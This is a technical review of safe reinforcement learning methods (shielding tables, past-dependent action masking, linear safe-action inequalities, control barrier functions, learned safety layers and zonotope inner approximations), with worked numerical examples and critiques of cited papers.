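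Leaving out variables that do not affect safety can greatly reduce the number of states. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) leaves out the coins in a Pac-Man game on a 15 × 19 grid, because only the ghost is dangerous. Each coin is either present or eaten, so including it would have doubled the number of states. Even without the coins, the model had more than 100,000 states.

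### Rules that depend on the past

Sometimes the current state is not enough to decide whether an action is safe. *Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) discusses a 100-litre hot water tank that must neither run empty nor fill up. The controller must also wait at least three seconds between valve changes to protect the valve from wear. The water level alone does not show how long ago the valve last moved.

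The usual solution is to add the relevant part of the history to the state. A program translates the rule into an automaton, a machine whose state records that part of the history, and then solves the safety game on every combination of automaton state and system state. In the worst case, the number of automaton states is doubly exponential in the length of the rule.

Varricchione and colleagues instead attach a condition about the past to each action. For example, the controller may open the valve if the level is at most 93 litres and the valve has been closed for long enough. The program can check such a condition by storing only which parts of it were true one step earlier. The extra memory is therefore proportional to the length of the conditions and does not grow as the system runs.

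Some of the saving comes from shifting work to the engineer. The limit of 93 litres is safe because the tank gains at most 2 litres per second, so it holds at most 99 litres after three seconds. Solving the safety game would have found such a limit automatically, but here the engineer has to work it out in advance. The method also assumes that the conditions always leave at least one action available.

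### Cutting a continuous system into cells

A continuous system has infinitely many states, so a table cannot list them individually. In *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt (2022) divides the state space into equal squares, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and treats each as one state. For each square and action, a program computes all the squares that the system could reach from any point in that square. It then runs the backward computation on the squares.

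This makes the table more cautious, because an action must be safe from every point of a square. For example, the robot in the triangle could have a finite list of actions and a table with squares of side 0.2. The state (5, 4.5) lies in the square from 5 to 5.2 and from 4.4 to 4.6. At that state, the components of a safe action may add up to at most 0.3. At the far corner, (5.2, 4.6), the coordinates add up to 9.8 and the worst push adds 0.2, so the components may add up to at most 0. The table has to use this stricter limit for the whole square.

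The true limit is even stricter because the robot must also avoid squares that straddle the slanted edge. The program deletes these squares because they contain points outside the triangle, and such deletions can spread from square to square during the backward computation. In Brorholt's experiments, coarser grids gave more pessimistic tables, and some left no safe action even at the starting position.

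Smaller cells reduce the loss but need more memory. Halving their side length multiplies the number of cells by four in two dimensions and by 64 in six. Brorholt concludes that the technique is most useful for systems with few dimensions and fixed bounds.

*Uppaal Coshy* (2025) presents a tool that allows a different cell size for each variable. The paper includes a theorem that a shield for the grid is also a shield for the continuous system if each state uses the entry for its cell. The table is the most permissive for that grid, but a different grid may allow more actions. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) points out that rectangular cells often fit the system's motion badly, which adds many transitions and makes the table too cautious. Changing the coordinates first can help, and in extreme cases it makes a simple grid sufficient where no grid worked in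 the original coordinates.

The guarantee also depends on how the program finds the reachable cells. Exact computation is intractable for many systems that mix continuous motion with sudden changes, so Brorholt and colleagues simulate the system from systematically chosen points in each cell. As with testing actions on a grid, this doesn't check what lies between the points, so without further knowledge of the system the table is only approximately safe.

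### Looking only at nearby states

During training, the learner may visit only a small part of a huge table, so a program can save computation by evaluating actions only in states the learner might reach soon. Heck and colleagues mention an earlier method that does this by looking a limited number of steps ahead.

A program that doesn't know the safe region can miss danger if it looks too few steps ahead. On the slope, "down" in cell 2 leads to cell 3, which is not a ditch. But from there the robot may slip to cell 4 and then into cell 5, so the program has to look three steps ahead to detect the danger. If it knows the safe region, it only has to look one step ahead.

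Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, use the look-ahead to choose between safe actions. Their method assumes a safety controller already exists. Before each move, the program checks whether the learner's preferred actions stay safe for the next N steps. If not, it copies the learner's estimates of how good each action is in nearby states. It then improves the copies by simulating moves with the unsafe ones corrected, and picks a safe action that looks good under the new estimates.

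They tested this on 6 × 6 and 7 × 7 grids that had changed since the learner trained on them. In one test, new obstacles blocked the learned route, and a shield that only stopped the learner left it stuck forever. With N = 1, the learner found a way around that was on average 6% longer than the shortest route, at 1.15 seconds per step. With N = 2, the route was only 5% longer, but each step took 1.76 seconds. In another test, a gate blocked the route and opened at the third step, so the learner that stopped and waited did best.

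The grids were tiny and the obstacles did not move. If an obstacle could move one cell per step, it could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of either grid. Jin and colleagues also warn that dividing a continuous system finely enough for this method could produce too many states.

### Accepting a small probability of harm

The backward computation treats every possible slip as if it will happen. If the robot always climbs and slips only 10% of the time from cells 3 and 4, its chance of ending in the ditch is 1.1% starting from cell 3 and 11% starting from cell 4. With a risk threshold of 5%, the shield could therefore allow the robot to enter cell 3.

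Such a threshold applies to one decision at a time, on the assumption that the learner will be as careful as possible afterwards. A robot that keeps returning to cell 3 takes the 1.1% risk on each visit, and after 100 visits its total risk is about 67%. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges this weakness but still allows any action after which the learner could keep the risk low. The alternative of counting risks already taken tends to be more restrictive and harder to compute.

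Heck and colleagues proved that some trade-off between safety and permissiveness is unavoidable. Suppose a robot enters the left or right room with equal probability. Each room offers a harmless action and one that always causes harm, and the total probability of harm may be at most 50%. A policy that takes the harmful action in only one room, whichever it is, is acceptable, but one that takes it in both is not. When the robot is in the left room, the shield has no way to determine what the policy would have done in the right one, so it must either block an acceptable policy or let an unacceptable one through. This problem doesn't arise when the limit is zero, so an ordinary table can then be both safe and as permissive as possible.

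In their tests, a threshold shield allowed almost every action on a power-management model, and the probability of reaching a bad state was 47.9%, against a limit of 1%. Their own online shield starts with only the safest actions. After each run, it adds choices that the policy made, provided the worst-case total stays within the limit. In a drone model with 87,000 states and a limit of 20%, it allowed 73% of actions, compared with 16% for the ordinary table. The threshold shield happened to do better there, allowing 92% with a 13.9% probability of harm, but it did not guarantee staying within the limit. On this model, the online shield answered about 900 queries per second and the ordinary table about 2,200, including the time for simulation.

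#### Making the learner budget its risk

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid the problem by making the learner commit in advance. They add a budget to each state, which is the highest probability of harm that the learner may still incur. With each action, the learner also chooses a new budget for each possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the probabilities of reaching those states, may not exceed the current budget. In the two-room example, the learner starts with a budget of 0.5. It can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, which allows the harmful action only on the left.

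No state may receive a budget smaller than its unavoidable risk, so the method first computes an upper bound on that risk for every state. The usual algorithm, value iteration, approaches the true risk from below, so stopping it early would give an underestimate. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a variant that also gives an upper bound. The variant avoids linear programming, which scales poorly to large models.

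The method was tested on models with 81 to more than 100,000 states. It kept the risk within the limit throughout training and earned more reward than two standard algorithms that treat safety as a constraint. Learning was slightly slower than without protection in most tasks and much slower in two, where the shortest route was too dangerous.

The limit applies to each run, so harm can still happen during training. The Pac-Man learner trained for 500,000 steps in runs of at most 1,000 steps, so there were at least 500 runs. With a limit of 1% per run, five collisions with the ghost would be compatible with the guarantee.

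### Splitting a scene into smaller ones

In traffic, each additional road user multiplies the number of states. Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments*, studied a car crossing an intersection. With one other car and one pedestrian, and with positions in steps of 2 metres and speeds in steps of 2 metres per second, the table had about 23 million states. For each state and each of four acceleration levels, it stored the probability of crossing safely. The learner could choose any level whose probability was above a threshold. If there was none, it had to take the safest level.

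For busier scenes, the program looks up each combination of one car, one pedestrian and one obstacle and uses the lowest probability. The table stays the same size, but the number of lookups grows in proportion to the number of cars. With one pedestrian and more than seven cars, the program could not finish within the 0.1-second decision step, although Bouton and colleagues note that the lookups could run in parallel.

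They think the lowest probability may be too cautious for crowded scenes. It can also be too optimistic. For example, the learner's car may need to brake to avoid one vehicle and accelerate to avoid another. Each danger is easy to avoid on its own, so both lookups return a high probability, but no action avoids both. The guarantee for the small scene therefore does not extend to the full one. The protected policies had no collisions in 10,000 simulations, which is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3 in 10,000.

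### Finding where the shield can stay off

*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) saves time by running the shield only where a trained network might choose an unsafe action. A program splits the network's input space into regions and estimates from samples which ones are safe. For each region that appears safe, a verifier then tries to prove that the network never chooses an unsafe action there. The shield runs in all regions without such a proof.

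On a simple navigation task, running the shield at every step made the system 31 to 40 times slower than the network alone. With the proofs, the shield was active 29% to 45% of the time, and the system was 13 to 22 times slower. Verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per network on a computing cluster. On a second task, the slowdown fell from a factor of 4.4–4.8 to a factor of 1.5–3.6. For that task, the researchers skipped the formal proof to save time and relied on the estimates, so the guarantee is only probabilistic.

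This is hard to use during training, because each proof covers one fixed network and may not hold after the next update. Regions where every action is safe would suit training better, since they do not depend on the policy. For example, the robot in the triangle could skip the lookup whenever it is far enough from all three walls.

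## Safe actions written directly as inequalities

A table needs a finite list of actions, and usually a finite list of states as well. If the dynamics are linear and the safe region is a polytope, a program can do without both, because a few inequalities describe every safe action in every state. Suppose the next state is

s' = As + Ba + w

where A and B are fixed matrices (so A no longer stands for the set of all actions). The safe region is Hs ≤ h, with one row of H for each side. An action is safe if the next state satisfies every row under every disturbance:

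H(As + Ba + w) ≤ h for all w ∈ W

Moving everything except the action to the right gives

HBa ≤ h − HAs − Hw for all w ∈ W

This is still an infinite number of conditions, one for each w. But each row is hardest to satisfy for the w that makes that row of Hw largest, and an action that satisfies the row for this w satisfies it for all others. Write d for the column of these largest values, one per row. The safe action set then consists of all allowed actions with

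HBa ≤ h − HAs − d

The description is exact even though different rows may have different worst disturbances, because a safe action must satisfy every row under every disturbance. Tabas and Zhang (2021) use the same argument in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems* to prove that the safe action set is a polytope.

HB, HA and h − d do not depend on the state, so a program can compute them once, before training. In each state it then only has to multiply HA by s and subtract the result from h − d. With 12 state variables and 100 sides, that takes 1,200 multiplications. As the state changes, the sides of the safe action set move in and out, but their directions stay the same.

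For the robot in the triangle, A and B leave their inputs unchanged, and d is (0.1, 0.1, 0.2). At (5, 4.5), the three rows become

−a1 ≤ 4.9, −a2 ≤ 4.4, a1 + a2 ≤ 0.3

The first two inequalities always hold, because neither component can be below −1. The third cuts one corner off the square of allowed actions, leaving a pentagon with corners (−1, −1), (1, −1), (1, −0.7), (−0.7, 1) and (−1, 1). The missing triangle has two sides of length 1.7 and an area of 1.445. The square has an area of 4, so about 64% of the robot's actions are safe.

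### Zonotope regions and round obstacles

The formula needs a list of the region's sides, which can be enormous if the region is a zonotope in many dimensions. Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026), in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, write inequalities for a quadrotor directly from the generators. For a chosen direction v, they require that

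v·(As + Ba) ≤ (largest v·x in the region) − (largest v·w in W)

Both terms on the right are easy to compute for zonotopes. However, the inequalities guarantee safety only if the chosen directions include the one perpendicular to each side of the region. The paper's appendix, as printed, uses the generators as directions, which works for boxes but not for zonotopes in general. For example, the parallelogram with generators (1, 0) and (1, 1) does not contain the point (1, −1), but that point passes the check in both generator directions. A program that used only these directions could therefore accept unsafe actions.

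In another of their tasks, a point robot moves by s' = s + a among round obstacles. The safe actions form a non-convex set, and Stolz and colleagues keep a convex part of it by writing one inequality per obstacle:

n·a ≤ distance from the robot to the obstacle's surface

Here n is the unit vector pointing from the robot to the obstacle's centre. The inequality keeps the robot on its own side of a flat wall that touches the obstacle at the point nearest the robot. Standing still always satisfies the inequality, so at least one action is always allowed.

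The inequality also rules out some safe actions. Suppose the robot is at (0, 0) and an obstacle of radius 1 has its centre at (1.2, 1.6), 2 units away. The inequality is then 0.6a1 + 0.8a2 ≤ 1. The action (1, 0.55) gives 1.04 and fails, although it would leave the robot 1.07 units from the centre, just outside the obstacle. For more general nonlinear systems, a program has to fit a simple shape inside the safe action set.

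### Mapping a box onto the safe actions

A neural network can easily keep each output between −1 and 1, but it has no simple way to keep its outputs inside a polytope that changes with the state. Tabas and Zhang solve this with the gauge map, a formula that turns each point of a box into a different safe action.

The map needs one action in the interior of the safe action set to serve as its centre. Tabas and Zhang get this action from a simple linear controller that they compute together with the safe region. The network's output v determines which direction to move from the centre and what fraction of the distance to the edge to cover. If v lies 70% of the way from the centre of the box to its edge, the map returns the action 70% of the way from the central action to the edge of the safe action set, in the same direction.

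To compute this, measure actions from the central action and write the polytope as Fx ≤ r. Let ‖v‖ be the size of the largest component of v, and let γ(v) be the largest of the ratios F_i·v / r_i over all rows i. The map sends v to

(‖v‖ / γ(v)) v

and sends 0 to the central action. For the robot at (5, 4.5), standing still can serve as the central action. The output (0.5, 0.5) has ‖v‖ = 0.5. The row a1 + a2 ≤ 0.3 gives the largest ratio, 1/0.3, so the map multiplies v by 0.15 and returns (0.075, 0.075). The components of this action add up to 0.15, half of what the row allows. The output (−0.5, −0.5) stays as it is, because the polytope and the box have the same edge in that direction.

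Krasowski and colleagues list the method under action masking. Every safe action corresponds to exactly one point of the box, so the learner can still choose any of them, but the map distorts distances. In the example, the map squeezes the quarter of the box where both components are positive into a triangle that makes up less than 2% of the pentagon. A learner that explores by adding random noise to the network's output would try the actions in that triangle far more often than if it sampled the pentagon uniformly.

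Tabas and Zhang tested the method on a simulated power grid with three generators, three loads and three controllable sources, such as batteries. The grid's frequency drifts when supply and demand differ, and the learner adjusts the three sources every 0.05 seconds to correct it. The generators' angles must stay within 0.1 radians of their normal values. The protected learner kept them there throughout training. A learner that was only penalized for violations exceeded the limit early in training, learned to stay within it, and then exceeded it again in testing.

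The simulation was built to satisfy the proof's assumptions, as in the quadrotor experiments of Krasowski and colleagues, so the lack of violations is no evidence about a real grid, which is nonlinear. The cost-function values are more informative about learning. In test runs from one starting state, the learned policy had a lower value than the linear controller, although both had the same safe region. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists the gauge map among the methods that enforce hard limits on grid frequency.

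### Control barrier functions

Engineers often describe a physical system by how fast its state is changing:

ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)a

Here f(s) is the change in state without any action, and the matrix g(s) gives the effect of each action component. Both may depend on the state in a complicated way, but the action enters linearly. Cars, quadrotors and robot arms often have models of this form. With such a model, a control barrier function can reduce safety to one linear inequality in the action.

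A control barrier function b assigns a number to each state. The number is zero or positive inside the safe region and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require that in each state, some allowed action satisfies

db/dt ≥ −α(b(s))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as α(b) = 0.5b. The value of b may fall quickly while it is large, but it must fall more slowly as the system approaches the boundary. At the boundary, where b = 0, it may not fall at all.

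By the chain rule, db/dt is ∇b·f(s) + ∇b·g(s)a, where ∇b is the gradient of b. The condition is therefore

(∇b·g(s)) a ≥ −∇b·f(s) − α(b(s))

In a given state, everything in the inequality except a is a known number. The actions that satisfy it form a half-space, meaning all points on one side of a flat boundary.

Consider a boat on a river, 10 metres upstream of a weir. The current carries it towards the weir at 0.2 metres per second, and the motor adds a speed a between −1 and 1. If p is the distance the boat has travelled, then dp/dt = a + 0.2. Take b = 10 − p, the remaining distance, and α(b) = 0.5b. Since db/dt = −a − 0.2, the condition becomes

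a ≤ 0.5(10 − p) − 0.2

After 9 metres, the motor may add at most 0.3 metres per second. At the weir, it must push back with at least 0.2 metres per second to cancel the current. If the current could vary between 0.1 and 0.3, the engineer would have to subtract 0.3 instead of 0.2, just as d covers the worst disturbance in the linear formula.

The half-space can leave out harmless actions. With α(b) = b, the boat could add 0.8 metres per second instead of 0.3 at the same point. An engineer chooses α, so two correct designs for the same region can give the learner different sets of actions.

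#### Signs

Papers differ in which sign they use for safe states. Ames and colleagues use positive values, as this report does, and call the function h. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) does the same. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Breeden, Garg and Panagou, 2021) uses negative values for safe states, so its condition limits how fast h may rise.

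Krasowski and colleagues print the condition as dh/dt ≥ α(h), without the usual minus sign. If positive values are safe, the condition as printed would force the boat to retreat from the weir wherever it is. After 5 metres, the boat would need a ≤ −2.7, which is beyond the motor's power. Anyone who copies a formula should check that it allows b to fall inside the region but not at the boundary.

### Finding a valid function

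Once b is known, the half-space costs almost nothing to compute. The difficulty lies in finding b, which engineers do before training. Suppose the boat is on still water and a sets its acceleration instead of its speed. With b = 10 − p, the derivative is db/dt = −v, where v is the speed. The action no longer appears in the condition, so the inequality cannot separate safe actions from unsafe ones. A boat that reaches the weir at full speed cannot stop there, so b has to take the braking distance into account. If the strongest braking is 1 metre per second squared, a suitable function for a boat moving towards the weir is

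b = 10 − p − v²/2

Then db/dt = −v(1 + a). At the boundary, the condition requires a = −1, which is full braking and within the boat's power.

Most systems are harder than this. Wang and colleagues say that no universal formula exists, and describe several ways to search:

- For systems with few state variables, a program can compute the largest possible safe region on a grid.
- For polynomial dynamics, it can search for a polynomial b, but this scales poorly as the number of variables and the degree grow.
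- In high dimensions, engineers can train a neural network to represent b. The network is only a candidate until someone proves that it satisfies the condition.

Krasowski and colleagues add that finding b is especially hard when obstacles move.

#### Limited actions and conflicting constraints

The half-space may contain no action that the system can carry out. If the boat's motor could push back at only 0.1 metres per second, the condition at p = 9.9 metres would require a ≤ −0.15, which the motor cannot achieve. In that case b = 10 − p is not a control barrier function, because the definition requires every safe state to have an available action that satisfies the condition. This mistake is easy to make because the inequality looks just as valid as before.

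Barrier functions can also conflict with each other. Suppose a barge follows the boat at 0.5 metres per second, and a second function keeps the boat ahead of it. When the boat has travelled 9.8 metres and the barge is 0.2 metres behind, the function for the weir requires a ≤ −0.1 and the function for the barge requires a ≥ 0.2. The motor can satisfy either condition but not both. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) warns of the same problem when one constraint limits the state and another limits the input.

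Some recent work identifies cases without such conflicts. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves that upper and lower bounds on several quantities are always compatible if the action can influence each quantity independently. The proof assumes unlimited actions, so it does not cover real motors, which have limits. *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025) shows that two constraints on a quadrotor can conflict only when an obstacle is above it, exactly on its thrust axis. The quadrotor can leave such a position immediately, but until it does, the controller has to relax one constraint.

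The linear formula HBa ≤ h − HAs − d does not have this problem when the region is a robust control invariant set, because some allowed action always satisfies all the rows at once. With barrier functions, the engineer has to prove that such an action exists under all the constraints and action limits combined.

#### Between one action and the next

The safety theorem for control barrier functions assumes a controller that reacts continuously, but a reinforcement learner usually picks an action and holds it until the next step. If the boat has travelled 9 metres, the condition allows a = 0.3, which gives a total speed of 0.5 metres per second. If the learner holds this action for 3 seconds, the boat travels another 1.5 metres and goes over the weir.

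Breeden and colleagues repair this by adding a margin to the condition. With positive values for safe states, one of their versions is

db/dt ≥ −cb/T + ηT/2

where T is the length of a step, c is a number above 0 and at most 1, and η limits how quickly db/dt can fall during a step. For the boat, db/dt is constant while the learner holds an action, so η is 0. With c = 1, the boat may approach the weir at a speed of at most b/T. If steps last 3 seconds, that is 0.33 metres per second after 9 metres, so the boat reaches the weir exactly at the end of the step and does not cross it.

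The margin ηT/2 is less than half the margin in an earlier method, so it leaves more actions available. In simulations of a wheeled robot avoiding an obstacle and a spacecraft turning, the new conditions let the systems complete tasks that the earlier method had blocked.

*Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) instead accepts a slightly larger region and shows that the system stays inside it if the controller acts often enough. This is enough only if the original region leaves some room before real harm occurs. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) uses the model to predict b at the end of the step and adds a margin to cover the time before then.

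If b is checked only at the end of each step, the safe actions may no longer form a half-space. Wang and colleagues note that the resulting problem is generally non-convex, even when the action enters the dynamics linearly. For example, if a point robot must end the step outside a round obstacle, its safe actions are all those outside a disc.

### Learned linear models

The half-spaces so far come from a known model. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, learned them from data. Their method predicts a measured quantity c, such as the temperature in a data centre, one step ahead:

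c(s') ≈ c(s) + k(s)·a

A small neural network computes k(s), which describes how strongly each action component affects c. If c must not exceed a limit L, the model accepts an action a when k(s)·a ≤ L − c(s). The accepted actions again form a half-space, and if only one constraint matters at a time, a short formula gives the accepted action nearest to any rejected one.

Dalal and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 episodes of random actions for each of four simulated tasks, in which a ball or a spaceship had to stay within walls. A single hidden layer of ten neurons was enough. They then trained ten learners per task with this safety layer, and none of the 40 broke a limit in evaluation. Penalizing violations in the reward did not prevent them at any setting they tried.

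The method is as fast as the verified inequalities, but it does not prove that actions are safe. Nothing bounds the network's error in states or actions that the data did not cover. The formula also predicts that c stays the same when a = 0, which is wrong for a spaceship that is already moving towards a wall. Dalal and colleagues left a gap between the limit L and the wall so that the layer would start correcting early. This worked in their tasks, but they did not prove that the gap was wide enough. They also found that a network with smaller prediction errors could make a worse safety layer, so accuracy on recorded data is not a reliable measure of safety.

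If the prediction error is proven never to exceed e, then every action in the half-space k(s)·a ≤ L − c(s) − e keeps c within its limit for one step. But proving such a bound requires a model of the real system, which the learned layer was meant to replace. Even with the bound, the next state might have no acceptable action, because c ≤ L limits a measurement and does not necessarily define an invariant region.

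## Fitting the largest simple shape inside the safe actions

The formula HBa ≤ h − HAs − d needs linear dynamics and a list of the region's sides. If the dynamics are nonlinear, or the region is a zonotope with too many sides to list, a program can look for a box or another simple shape that lies wholly inside the safe action set. It describes each shape in a chosen family by a few numbers and searches for the largest one whose every action is verified. *Excluding the Irrelevant* states this as an optimization problem, which the program solves again in each state:

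maximize the size of P

subject to P ⊆ allowed actions and Reach(s, P) ⊆ R

Here P is the shape, and Reach(s, P) contains every state that any action in P may lead to from s. P is an inner approximation of the set of safe actions, so the learner can take any action in P without a further test.

### The largest box for the robot

For the robot at (5, 4.5), let P be a box with centre (c1, c2) and half-widths p1 and p2. The robot's strength requires c1 + p1 ≤ 1 and c1 − p1 ≥ −1, and the same for the second component. The upper right corner is the most dangerous action in the box, so it must satisfy a1 + a2 ≤ 0.3:

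c1 + c2 + p1 + p2 ≤ 0.3

The largest box that meets these conditions has its centre at (−0.425, −0.425) and half-widths of 0.575, so both components range from −1 to 0.15. The box has an area of 1.3225 and the pentagon of safe actions has an area of 2.555, so the box covers about 52% of the safe actions.

The program must be able to move the centre. A box centred on (0, 0), as the set of all actions is, can only extend from −0.15 to 0.15 in each component, so it covers about 3.5% of the pentagon's area.

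Even the largest box can leave out the actions most useful for the task. Suppose the robot has to travel along the slanted edge towards (10, 0). The pentagon contains (1, −0.7), a move to the right at full strength, but the box limits a1 to 0.15. Another box, from −1 to 1 in the first component and from −1 to −0.7 in the second, includes that move but covers only 23% of the pentagon. The optimization weights all actions equally because it has no information about the reward.

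### The fit for a general system

The appendix of *Excluding the Irrelevant* extends this to nonlinear systems. As in the safety test for nonlinear systems, the program uses a linear formula near the current state and treats its error as part of the disturbance:

s' = As + Ba + w'

The disturbance w' comes from an enlarged set W', which also covers the curvature of the system's path between two steps. For example, suppose a car moves sideways by 2 sin(a) metres at a steering angle a between −0.5 and 0.5 radians. A program can use 2a instead if it adds an error of up to 0.042 metres in either direction to the disturbance. Since W' must be fixed before the program computes P, it must cover the error for all allowed actions. A linear formula that is inaccurate for extreme actions can therefore shrink P even if P ends up far from those extremes.

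P itself is a zonotope built from a template. The engineer chooses the directions of the generators g1, …, gm in advance, and the program chooses the centre c and the lengths p1, …, pm:

P = { c + p1β1g1 + … + pmβmgm : −1 ≤ βi ≤ 1 }

The reachable set for all of P is then also a zonotope. Its centre is As + Bc plus the centre of W', and its generators are p1Bg1, …, pmBgm and the generators of W'. The centre and generators depend linearly on the unknowns c and p.

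If R has a manageable list of sides, the program can require exact containment. For each side v·x ≤ q, the condition is

v·(As + Bc) + p1|v·Bg1| + … + pm|v·Bgm| + (largest v·w' in W') ≤ q

This is linear because the lengths are never negative and the program can compute the absolute values in advance. The robot's condition c1 + c2 + p1 + p2 ≤ 0.3 is an example.

### Linear conditions for a zonotope region

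If R is a zonotope with too many sides, exact containment is hard to check, so the program uses the sufficient conditions from *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems*. Let R have centre r and generator matrix Y, and let the reachable set have centre x and generator matrix X. The program looks for a matrix Γ and a vector δ with

X = YΓ and r − x = Yδ

such that the absolute values in each row of Γ, plus the absolute value of the matching entry of δ, add up to at most 1.

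Under these conditions, every generator of the reachable set is a combination of the region's generators. Any point of the reachable set has the form x + Xξ, where each entry of ξ lies between −1 and 1. Substituting the conditions into this expression gives r + Y(Γξ − δ). The limit on the rows keeps each entry of Γξ − δ between −1 and 1, so the point lies in R.

For example, the hexagon with generators (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) contains the rectangle with the same centre and generators (1, 1) and (0.5, −0.5). The rectangle's first generator is the hexagon's third, and its second is 0.5 × (1, 0) − 0.5 × (0, 1). The rectangle fits because the absolute values of the coefficients on each hexagon generator add up to at most 1.

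The conditions can fail even when containment holds, because they require one fixed matrix Γ for all points in the reachable set. Containment only requires suitable coefficients for each point, and these may depend on the point in a more complicated way than a fixed matrix allows.

In practice, the loss is usually small. *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* compares how far the inner zonotope could grow under the linear conditions and under an exact check, using more than 10,000 random zonotopes in three to ten dimensions. The difference was below 1% in nearly 98% of cases and never above 10%. A search for failures found a three-dimensional case in which the inner zonotope fit but did not satisfy the linear conditions, and shrinking it by less than 1% was enough to satisfy them. The paper predicts larger losses above ten dimensions, where the exact answer could not be computed.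 The three-dimensional quadrotor in *Excluding the Irrelevant* has 12 state variables, so it is slightly outside the tested range.

The conditions are also suitable for fitting the inner set because they remain linear when X and x contain its unknown lengths and centre, as long as Y is fixed. The randomized test of Eisenbrand and colleagues lacks this advantage because it checks one given zonotope at a time.

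### Replacing the volume

The program still needs a measure of size. The exact volume of a zonotope with m generators in n dimensions is a sum over every choice of n generators. With 36 generators in six dimensions, there are almost two million terms. *Excluding the Irrelevant* therefore maximizes the geometric mean of the lengths:

(p1 · p2 · … · pm)^(1/m)

For a box, this gives the box with the largest volume, because the volume is a constant times the product of the half-widths. With more generators than dimensions, the result may not be the largest zonotope. The product is zero if any length is zero, so every generator gets some length, even those that the largest zonotope would omit. Walter and colleagues, who use the same objective with randomly chosen directions, note that this objective favours round shapes over elongated ones.

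The paper's template for a point robot among obstacles has generators in the directions (1, 1), (1, −1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Fitting it to the pentagon gives the first generator a length of about 0.14 and each of the others about 0.29, and the resulting shape covers 65% of the safe actions. The largest zonotope drops the first generator, lengthens the others to 0.38 and covers 69%. No zonotope can cover more, because every zonotope is symmetric about its centre and the pentagon is not.

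| Shape for the robot at (5, 4.5) | Share of the safe actions | Largest a1 |
|---|---|---|
| Box centred on (0, 0) | 3.5% | 0.15 |
| Largest box | 52% | 0.15 |
| Four-direction zonotope, geometric mean | 65% | 0.44 |
| Largest zonotope | 69% | 0.53 |
| Exact inequalities | 100% | 1 |

### Why the program is quick to solve

Maximizing the geometric mean is the same as maximizing the sum of the logarithms of the lengths. This sum is concave (it curves downwards everywhere) and all the constraints are linear, so the problem is convex and any locally best solution is also the best overall. The problem can be written as an exponential cone program, a standard form in which the unknowns satisfy linear conditions and lie in a convex cone that describes logarithms. General-purpose solvers handle this form efficiently.

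Most of the unknowns are entries of Γ, which has one entry for each pair of an inner and an outer generator. A reachable set with 20 generators and a region with 50 give 1,000 entries. Kulmburg and colleagues bound the number of operations needed to check the linear conditions alone, and their bound grows with the number of entries to the power 3.5. Doubling the number of generators in both sets quadruples the number of entries and multiplies this bound by 128. The growth is polynomial, but the program has to solve the problem at every training step.

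### Choosing the directions

Boxes work badly when a safe action requires two components to move together. The two-dimensional quadrotor in *Excluding the Irrelevant* has two thrust inputs, whose sum lifts the vehicle and whose difference tilts it. In the model, holding the largest difference would tilt the vehicle by about 79 degrees, while the state limits allow only 15. The inputs must therefore stay close in value, whether they are high or low.

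For example, suppose two inputs between −1 and 1 may differ by at most 0.1. The safe actions then form a thin diagonal strip with an area of 0.39. The largest box inside it is a square with sides of 0.1, which covers less than 3% of the strip, while a zonotope with generators along (1, 1) and (1, −1) covers 97%. The paper's template for this quadrotor contains both directions and (1, 0).

According to the paper, the optimization problem was often infeasible with boxes on this quadrotor. A poor fit does not fully explain this, because any zonotope with positive area contains a small box that would satisfy the same containment conditions. The solver may have failed on boxes with almost no width. Stolz and colleagues later trained learners with boxes on a version of the same task, and boxes gave the highest returns with one of two learning algorithms, so they are usable there.

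The choice of action coordinates also matters. For the three-dimensional quadrotor, *Excluding the Irrelevant* uses a four-dimensional box as the template. The four inputs are the vertical acceleration and three angular accelerations, so the action doesn't include the coupling between the rotors.

A box fits worse as the number of action components grows, even when the set of safe actions extends equally far in every direction. The paper's simulated walking robot has six motors with a limit on their combined power, so the permitted actions form a ball. The largest box inside a ball covers 64% of it in two dimensions but less than 6% in six. The paper instead uses a zonotope with 36 generators. The power limit is the same in every state, so the zonotope needs to be fitted only once for the whole of training.

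### Obstacles and separate pieces

For a round obstacle, *Excluding the Irrelevant* uses the same flat boundary as Stolz and colleagues, but requires the whole shape to stay on the robot's side of it:

n·c + p1|n·g1| + … + pm|n·gm| ≤ distance to the obstacle's surface

Here n is again the unit vector towards the obstacle's centre. For the robot at (0, 0) and the obstacle of radius 1 around (1.2, 1.6), the largest box ranges from −1 to 1 in the first component and from −1 to 0.5 in the second. It covers 78% of the actions that the half-space allows.

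The earlier paper misprints the formula for the boundary, which matters to anyone implementing this. For an obstacle with centre o and radius r, the boundary is at n·x = n·o − r, as Stolz and colleagues print it. The earlier paper has n·(o − n)r on the right-hand side, which agrees when r = 1. For a robot at the origin and an obstacle of radius 2 whose centre is 3 units away, the correct boundary is 1 unit from the robot, while the misprinted one is 4 units away, behind the obstacle's centre.

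A single convex shape also cannot cover separate pieces of the safe set. For the car approaching the parked van, an interval of safe shifts can lie on only one side of the van. If the program always keeps the larger piece, it may switch sides from one step to the next as the car drifts, and so disallow a manoeuvre the learner has already begun.

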